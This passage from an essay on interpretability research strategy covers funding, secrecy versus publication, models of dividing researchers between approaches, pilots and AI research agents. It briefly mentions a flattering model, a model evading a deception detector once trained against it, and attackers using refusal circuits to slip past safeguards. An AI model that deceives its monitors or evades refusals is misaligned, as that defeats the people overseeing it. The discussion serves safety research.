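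Working with companies would give universities more money and access, but their needs conflict. According to *Position* (2026), a proposal for contracts between universities and companies, academics have to publish enough for others to repeat the work, while companies that contribute private data need to keep the trained model, or enough detail to rebuild it, from getting out. The conflict is worse in interpretability research because a good paper may consist of details about how the model works inside.

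Academics who avoid company money still need other funding. Orgad and colleagues' acknowledgments list the US National Science Foundation, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, a gift from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's foundation and a grant connected with Samsung. Readers can't tell from an acknowledgment whether money influenced anyone's conclusions. A group with several funders can keep working after offending one of them, whereas a company researcher has one employer. The risk of funder influence is greater in a small specialty where a single donor pays for most of the work, because researchers may choose questions with that donor in mind.

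Depending on AI companies doesn't always keep researchers quiet. In an essay for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised, Potts advised the field to "diversify away from AI safety". He noted that when OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively flattering, people discovered the problem from its behaviour and fixed it with better training and instructions. As far as the public knew, interpretability had played no part. He wanted the field to stay "creative, chaotic" and to show more success at improving models. The next month, Anthropic published its Sonnet audit, which came close to the kind of safety success he had found lacking.

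### Whether to publish everything

The potential of interpretability to improve models may also be a reason to keep findings secret. If researchers learn how AI systems work, other people could use that knowledge to make the systems more powerful before anyone knows how to make them safe. Supporters of secrecy therefore think researchers should share such findings only with people, at various organisations, who have promised not to use them to advance AI's capabilities. They accept that secrecy slows research, and in 2023 they thought interpretability still needed to grow and was not yet close to such findings. But they expected that before the field succeeded enough to matter for safety, it would find ways to make AI significantly more capable. They would first restrict research that directly makes AI more capable, much of which was being done in the open.

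Potts gives reasons to take the possibility seriously, although he presents them as good news. In 2013 two researchers used a new way of looking inside an image classifier to build a better one. The discovery of *induction heads*, which continue repeated patterns such as "ABABA", led to better designs for a different family of language models. Amodei's plan to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability also depends on it improving products. None of this shows that interpretability has sped up AI much. Most recent gains came from other work, and Potts wrote partly because many colleagues thought interpretability had led to no improvements.

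Barez and colleagues defend openness but are mainly concerned with attackers. Someone who learns which circuit makes a model refuse dangerous requests could write requests that avoid triggering it. Techniques for correcting a model's facts can insert false ones just as easily. They recommend that researchers warn the developer before publishing a weakness in a model people are using, and withhold some details when the danger warrants it. They don't think these risks justify restricting interpretability research in general, because openness lets other people repeat the work and find its mistakes.

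This is a sensible policy for a weakness that a developer can fix. It doesn't help with a discovery that makes every company's next model more capable, because the developer has nothing to fix and would welcome the discovery.

One commenter raised the same worry about curiosity, telling Ngo that it had driven much of the AI progress people now fear, and hesitated to encourage more of it. Ngo answered that early AI researchers were trying to understand thought, but that researchers largely put this aside when they began chasing higher scores with ever larger networks. He admitted that explanations like this are easy to fit to events afterwards.

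If the most important findings had to stay private, ambitious interpretability would tend to move out of universities, even where it needs only a laptop. Doctoral students have to publish a thesis, and academics who can't publish lose the main reward of the job, while companies and some nonprofits can employ people to do research that nobody outside will read. Companies would also be best able to turn a private finding into a more powerful model.

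Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a company was withholding a result because it was dangerous, valuable or embarrassing. A company that wanted people to believe the result was withheld because it was dangerous could let someone with no stake in its products read it and confirm the reason. Publishing is the better default for research on the small models that most university groups study, because the benefit of having others check the results appears to outweigh the risk, which looks low at present.

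## How to spread the field's effort under uncertainty

A field can divide its people between ambitious and pragmatic work without first settling which is better, though it is harder to decide how many should do each. A commenter under *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* doubted that anyone could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, but still wanted the field to pursue most of the ambitious research programmes, partly because they seemed more likely to carry over to very different AI systems. In an older debate, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant thought reverse engineering was very far from useful but still "a reasonable bet to put some resources in".

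### Why some people should try the less likely approach

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, tells a story about chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that a single chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so they all use them. In the story only model-building would have worked, so they never find the structure. Each chemist chose sensibly, but the community would have done better if a few had built models.

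Something similar happened with continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geologists had apparently rigorous calculations showing that nothing could move continents. A few, such as Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory anyway, and Kitcher thinks geology was better off for it.

The argument depends on diminishing returns. When 99 people are already taking X-ray photographs, one more adds very little, while the first model-builder may add a lot even if model-building is the worse method.

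Some invented numbers show how this could work in interpretability. Suppose the field has 100 researchers, and *n* people working on an approach succeed with probability

*p* = *q*(1 − exp(−*n*/20))

where exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*, and *q* is the chance that the approach would succeed with unlimited staff. Twenty people get 63% of that chance and sixty get 95%. Let *q* be 0.5 for pragmatic work and 0.1 for ambitious work, and suppose that the success of one has no bearing on the other. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

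| People on pragmatic work | People on ambitious work | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 49.7% |
| 90 | 10 | 51.4% |
| 80 | 20 | 52.3% |
| 72 | 28 | 52.5% |
| 60 | 40 | 52.0% |
| 50 | 50 | 50.9% |
| 0 | 100 | 9.9% |

At the best split, moving one more person in either direction gains nothing. Solving for that point gives

*n*₁ − *n*₂ = 20 ln(*o*₁ / *o*₂)

where *o* is each approach's odds, *q*/(1 − *q*). The odds here are 1 to 1 and 1 to 9, so pragmatic work should have 20 ln 9, or about 44, more people than ambitious work. That gives 72 and 28 in a field of 100. A field of fewer than 44 people should put everyone on pragmatic work and start to diversify only as it grows.

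Now suppose there is only a 30% chance that ambitious work will have time to finish before it is too late to matter. Its *q* falls to 0.03, and the best number of people on it falls to about 15. That number drops by only about half, while the chance drops by 70%, because the first few people on an approach add much more than the last few on a crowded one. But diversifying now gains very little, since the best split gives 50.1%, compared with 49.7% for pragmatic work alone.

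Nobody knows the true value of *q* for either approach, but in this example, keeping some ambitious work going matters more than getting its share exactly right. A funder who supports 28 ambitious researchers when 15 would be best loses 0.3 percentage points, and one who supports 15 when 28 would be best loses 0.5. A funder who supports none when 28 would be best loses 2.8.

Kitcher also considers a curve where research pays off slowly until enough people are involved, then quickly, then slowly again. Suppose an approach needs 60 people to reach its full potential. The first ten would achieve only 7% of that potential on this curve, compared with 39% on the earlier one. A token group doing ambitious research would then be close to useless, and the field would have to fund the work properly or not at all.

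Work on the Alignment Research Center's tiny unexplained models is probably closer to the first curve, since one person with a laptop can make progress on them. Parameter decomposition has needed a team, so it looks more like the second.

### Failing together, and unequal payoffs

Pragmatic and ambitious work could both fail if AI companies ignore what interpretability researchers find, or if future systems differ so much from current ones that none of the findings apply.

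Ambitious work could also serve as insurance, because it might succeed where pragmatic work fails. A supporter of ambitious work, commenting under *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, argues that pragmatic tools have a limited useful life. If a developer trains a model until a detector stops finding deception, the model may still deceive in ways the detector can't see. The commenter hopes that a fuller explanation would be harder to defeat and would let developers correct the cause of the deception.

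The next table keeps the same two values of *q*, 0.5 and 0.1, and changes only how the outcomes are related.

| Relation between the two approaches | Best number on ambitious work | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| They never both succeed | 34 | 56.3% |
| Independent | 28 | 52.5% |
| A shared obstacle has a 40% chance of defeating both | 18 | 50.2% |
| Ambitious work can succeed only where pragmatic work, with enough people, is certain to | 0 | 49.7% |

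Kitcher made the assumption in the first row to keep the algebra short. He reports that dropping it gives qualitatively similar conclusions, but the assumption makes diversifying look more valuable than it probably is in interpretability, where both approaches could work.

Funders have some control over whether projects fail together. An ambitious project that relies on the same sparse autoencoders, mentors and open models as the pragmatic projects is likely to fail when they do. A project that starts from different assumptions, such as one that takes apart a model's parameters instead of its activations, adds more to the portfolio even if it is no more likely to succeed.

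All of this assumes that an ambitious success is worth the same as a pragmatic one. Gao thinks the point of research is to make "big bets with big payoffs", and that few results could be as valuable as full understanding. If the benefits of the two kinds of success simply add up and an ambitious success is worth five times as much as a pragmatic one, the best split is 50 people on each kind of work. If it is worth ten times as much, 57 people should do ambitious work, and 45 still should if the chance of having enough time is only 30%.

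People who agree about the odds can therefore disagree widely about how to divide the effort. The relative payoff is also the input with the least evidence behind it, since nobody has ever had a complete explanation of a useful language model and seen what it was good for. If the imagined payoff is large enough, it can justify giving ambitious work almost any share of the effort. Anyone whose case for ambitious work depends on a tenfold payoff should say what people could do with a complete explanation that they couldn't do with a good partial one.

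### Whether researchers would divide themselves up

Nobody assigns interpretability researchers to approaches, so a good split has to come about some other way. Kitcher suggests that ambition might produce one. Suppose every scientist wants a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. As the more promising method becomes crowded, each person's chance falls, and some people move to the less promising one. Under some conditions, this brings selfish scientists close to the best split, whereas high-minded scientists who each choose the most promising method all end up on the same one.

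This doesn't happen in the interpretability example. With all 100 people on pragmatic work, each has a 0.497% chance of the prize. The first person to switch to ambitious work would have a 0.488% chance, so nobody switches. If an ambitious success brought twice the credit, 21 people would end up doing ambitious work, which is fairly close to the best number. A funder could provide the extra reward through larger prizes or more secure jobs.

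When an approach needs many people before it can make progress, one person gains nothing by switching to it alone. Kitcher's solution is for laboratory directors to move their whole groups at once. Company managers can do this too. Google DeepMind's team changed direction together, although it moved away from the approach that was less likely to succeed.

In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens defends the custom of giving all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first, arguing that it spreads scientists efficiently among research programmes when a second success adds little for society. In interpretability a second success often adds a lot, because an independent account of the same mechanism helps show whether the first was right. Romero argues in *Novelty vs. Replicability* (2017) that the custom systematically discourages replication. In Hill and Stein's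 model in *Race to the Bottom*, the most promising projects attract the most competitors, so scientists rush them and do them worst.

Credit doesn't always go to the first discoverer. In *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, Rubin and Schneider (2021) point out that individual scientists credit whoever they associate with an idea. Thomas Schelling is famous for a checkerboard model of how neighbourhoods become segregated, but James Sakoda had developed a more general version some twenty years earlier and published it in the same journal, one issue before Schelling's. In Rubin and Schneider's model, unequal social networks can give well-placed scientists more than their share of the credit and move the field away from the best division of labour.

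Company papers on AI already get far more citations than university ones. An interpretability student who expects a company's blog post to get the credit plausibly has less reason to spend years on an unpopular approach.

Scientists in Kitcher's model also know each method's chance of success, which he admits is an idealisation. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon criticise his and Strevens's models. Their project *Division of Cognitive Labor* instead treats research approaches as points on a landscape whose heights scientists learn only by exploring. Interpretability researchers don't know the odds either, so they can't respond to them as Kitcher's prize-seekers do.

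### Giving up on an approach too soon

A research community can abandon the better approach because of unlucky early results. *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) simulates scientists choosing between two methods. Each scientist tests only the method that currently looks better to them, then learns from their own results and those of the colleagues they talk to. If early results convince everyone that the better method is worse, they stop testing it and never discover the mistake. Communities that shared fewer results took longer to agree but were more often right, because small groups that hadn't heard the misleading results kept testing the better method.

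Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, give the real example of stomach ulcers. Early in the twentieth century, scientists disagreed about whether acid or bacteria caused them. In 1954 an influential but flawed study convinced scientists that bacteria couldn't live in the stomach. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall didn't overturn that conclusion until the 1980s.

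Interpretability could make the same kind of mistake. The field is small, many people in it read the same blog posts, and two of the three large company teams have turned away from full explanation, a year apart. If ambitious methods can do better than they have so far, few people may still be working on them to find out.

Sharing less would still be a poor remedy. The two methods in Zollman's simulation were almost equally good, succeeding 50% and 50.1% of the time. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner reran it with other values (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2016). With six scientists each making 1,000 attempts per round, the advantage of sharing less shrank to about two percentage points when the better method succeeded 51% of the time, and was effectively zero at 53%. Sharing less helped only when there were few scientists, little data and hardly any difference between the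 methods.

Interpretability has few researchers and noisy evidence, so it might be one of the cases where sharing less would help. But nobody can tell whether it is, and sharing less would certainly deprive researchers of useful results. Rosenstock and colleagues have more confidence in Zollman's broader conclusion that a community benefits from pursuing several approaches for a while. Using another model, Pöyhönen (2017) found in *Value of cognitive diversity in science* that a mix of search strategies helped only when the problem was hard enough, as reverse engineering surely is.

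Keeping teams apart temporarily can help check results. According to Wu and O'Connor, four teams on the Event Horizon Telescope project separately made images of the same black hole using different methods, and compared them only afterwards. Interpretability researchers could do the same by asking two groups to explain the same network and keeping them apart until both had finished.

Wu and O'Connor prefer to rely on funders to keep approaches alive. Decision theorists have studied a gambler who doesn't know which of several slot machines pays best. A good strategy is to play the machine that has paid best so far most of the time and occasionally try another, less often as evidence accumulates. A research field can do this without asking anyone to keep changing projects, as long as a few groups stay with the less popular options. Wu and O'Connor suggest protecting those groups with long-term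 grants, compensating their members for the extra risk, and using lotteries to choose among proposals when experts disagree about which are promising. A university professor who stays in one place for decades is well suited to this kind of funding.

Companies have reason to leave this exploration to others. In a model by Wu, a small group reads everyone else's research but publishes none of its own. This group tends to reach the truth more often because the others, who have less information, keep trying inferior options for longer, and the group learns from their attempts. Wu and O'Connor suggest that governments might require companies to share their findings after a fixed period. Such a rule for interpretability would need exceptions for findings that help attackers.

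Most of these models assume that the options are fixed and separate, but research on one problem can also make later problems easier. Gao expects that a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, the first in OpenAI's GPT series, would teach researchers a lot about how to make an interpretable GPT-2. If so, ambitious work on small models can be worth continuing even when it is clearly not the best way to make today's systems safer, and the field should explore more than the slot-machine models suggest. The field needs to explore less where a test of one approach also provides evidence about the other. Some tests already do this because pragmatic and ambitious researchers share many tools.

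### Paying to find out first

A funder has options besides funding a programme outright or rejecting it. Suppose a reverse-engineering programme costs 30 and has a 20% chance of producing something worth 100. Funding it outright returns 20 on average, for an expected loss of 10.

Now suppose a pilot study could reveal for certain whether the programme would succeed. There is a 20% chance that it would, in which case the funder goes ahead and gains 70. Otherwise, the funder stops. The pilot is therefore worth up to 0.2 × 70 = 14, even though the programme isn't worth funding without it.

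Real pilots are sometimes wrong. Suppose this one gives a positive result for 80% of programmes that would succeed and 20% of those that would fail. The result is positive 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, and half of those positives are correct. Going ahead after a positive result gains 0.5 × 100 − 30 = 20 on average, so the pilot is worth up to 0.32 × 20 = 6.4.

| Good programmes the pilot approves | Bad programmes the pilot approves | Most the pilot is worth |
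|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 14 |
| 80% | 20% | 6.4 |
| 80% | 40% | 1.6 |
| 80% | 50% | 0 |
| 30% | 20% | 0 |

The last two pilots provide some information but are worthless to this funder because they can't change its decision. Even after a positive result, the programme would lose money on average.

Approving too many bad programmes because their pilots looked good is a familiar problem in interpretability. Google DeepMind, for example, found that better scores for its sparse autoencoders didn't show whether the autoencoders were useful. The participants in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* disagreed about a similar score, the share of a model's performance that an explanation recovers. One pointed out that GPT-2, a small, old model, already achieves most of GPT-4's performance by this measure, so an explanation could recover 90% of GPT-4's performance and miss everything that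 makes it more dangerous than GPT-2. They roughly calculated that a convincing explanation would need to recover about 99%. Another replied that the difference between models may lie in a few crucial places, and that the experiments disturb the model in ways that make a good explanation look worse. Either way, an explanation that recovers half the performance is weak evidence that the full programme will work.

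The pilot in the bottom row misses too many good programmes, perhaps because it is too short. Time-boxed exploration is a kind of pilot. Besides the two-week target, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises researchers to stop every few days to ask what they have found, to extend the deadline no more than once, and preferably to have someone from outside the project help them judge the exploration at the end.

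Strict limits would have ended at least one good project. Christina Lu's team, supervised by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. They worked for a month or two without a clear goal before finding a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent the character. That led to practical tests, such as whether holding the model to this direction made it harder to trick into breaking its rules.

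Two weeks may be long enough to judge a steering vector but far too short to judge a new method for decomposing a network. Someone who applied the same limit to both would conclude, on almost no evidence, that ambitious projects rarely show promise.

A pilot also has to be worth the money and staff time it takes, which vary by institution. A university or small nonprofit can test an ambitious method on a tiny model for little more than a student's salary. The Alignment Research Center's challenge, with its numerical target, suits this kind of pilot well. A company could run the same pilot, but it would give up more if it had to take someone off an incident investigation.

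When a question is about a real product, the company that makes it can run an easier and more informative pilot than outsiders can. Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 took one pair of prompts, and no experiment on an open model could have shown whether steering would work on Claude. For many projects, a funder could hold back the large investment until two pilots have succeeded, one by outsiders on an open model and one inside a company. Somebody other than the method's inventors should judge the results, since people enthusiastic about their own method are likely to count too many failed pilots as successes.

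Everyone benefits from a pilot if researchers publish the results, so each institution would prefer another to pay for it. Pilots are therefore a good use of a funder's money. The participant who called reverse engineering a reasonable bet compared such support to industrial policy, in which a government subsidises an industry before it can compete. The participant accepted plenty of such support, provided that researchers eventually compare reverse engineering with other methods.

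### How much time is left

The 30% chance of enough time was invented, but any plan for the field includes a similar guess. In the example, about 21 of the 100 researchers would do ambitious work if the chance were 50%, and 4 would if it were 10%.

Nanda and colleagues particularly value work that pays off within two to five years because they think an early arrival of human-level AI is the most important possibility to influence. On this view, work that helps in a short, dangerous period may be worth more than work that helps in a longer, calmer one. They also expect long-term progress to come in short steps, which is a reason to prefer ambitious projects with measurable stages, but not to avoid ambitious projects altogether.

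If there turns out to be plenty of time, the field could expand ambitious work later, but it would need people already doing that work. A doctorate takes about five years, and new students need supervisors who know the subject. So even a funder who expects powerful AI soon has some reason to keep a core of researchers on ambitious work, in case the forecast is wrong.

### What the next researcher should do

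Advice to the next researcher is different from advice about the whole field, because it depends on what other researchers are already doing. If the 100 researchers in the example split evenly, one more person on pragmatic work raises the chance of success by 0.18 percentage points, compared with 0.02 on ambitious work. If 90 of them already do pragmatic work, one more person adds 0.03 points on pragmatic work and 0.15 on ambitious work. Someone can therefore consistently think that 28% of the field should do ambitious work and that the next person should do something else.

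The advice in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* depends on how many people are doing each kind of interpretability research. Nobody has those numbers, since Shallow Review's estimate covers only reverse engineering. A yearly count of who is doing what would cost little, and unlike many pilot projects, it could easily change a funder's decision.

The right advice also depends on where someone works. Suppose companies employ 60 of the 100 researchers and put them all on pragmatic work. The best split is still 72 on pragmatic work and 28 on ambitious work, so 12 of the 40 researchers outside companies should do pragmatic work and the other 28 should do ambitious work. Most of those 40 would then be pursuing the approach less likely to succeed, even if they were no better at it than company researchers.

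Funders should also consider what companies would pay for anyway. Since the breach of July 2026, that probably includes monitoring their own models, so a donor who pays for a similar monitor may partly replace money a company would have spent. This is less likely if the donor funds a study of a tiny network, which has no commercial use, or an independent check of a company's monitor, which the company may not want.

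### Cheap AI research labour

AI agents that do research could change these calculations by adding to the field's labour. In the earlier formula, the best split puts 44 more people on pragmatic work than on ambitious work. If agents tripled everyone's output, the field would have the equivalent of 300 researchers and should put 172 on pragmatic work and 128 on ambitious work. The ambitious share would rise from 28% to 43%, because extra pragmatic labour soon adds little.

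This assumes that agents help both approaches equally, but they may not. The coding agent at Carnegie Mellon spent about $600 on variations of existing tools and gained very little, whereas Anthropic's auditing agents did much better when many of them pooled their findings. Extra labour seems to help more when there are many leads to follow and a way to tell which are right than when the field lacks a new idea.

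Some large reverse-engineering projects have this need for labour. Gao says that people can often fully understand one of OpenAI's sparse circuits with a day's work. The decomposition of a 67-million-parameter language model used 9,972 pieces, so a single researcher explaining one piece a day would need about 40 years. Agents could propose explanations for every piece much faster, and a computer could test each explanation by using it to predict the effect of changing that piece. This could make such a project practical for a university group.

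Agents would also produce many plausible but wrong explanations, so these projects' results will be only as reliable as the tests used to check them. One supporter of ambitious work, commenting under Gao's essay, thinks current research may help prepare for automating more of it. Building strict tests seems the best preparation. This work is slow, doesn't need a frontier model and suits universities, though conferences would have to reward it.

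Cheap AI labour might still give companies an advantage, because agents run on compute. A company could set thousands of them to work on small-network puzzles without taking staff off urgent problems, and universities would lose part of the benefit they now get from cheap, patient human labour. How much they lose depends on whether outsiders can rent agents as good as the ones companies use internally. Most research groups can afford a $600 experiment, but a programme of ten thousand such runs would cost $6 million.

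Funders may therefore need to pay for AI labour as well as salaries. If agents are likely to become much cheaper and better within two years, it makes sense to postpone the most laborious parts of a large project and pay now for the pilots and tests that will show whether the project is worth doing.
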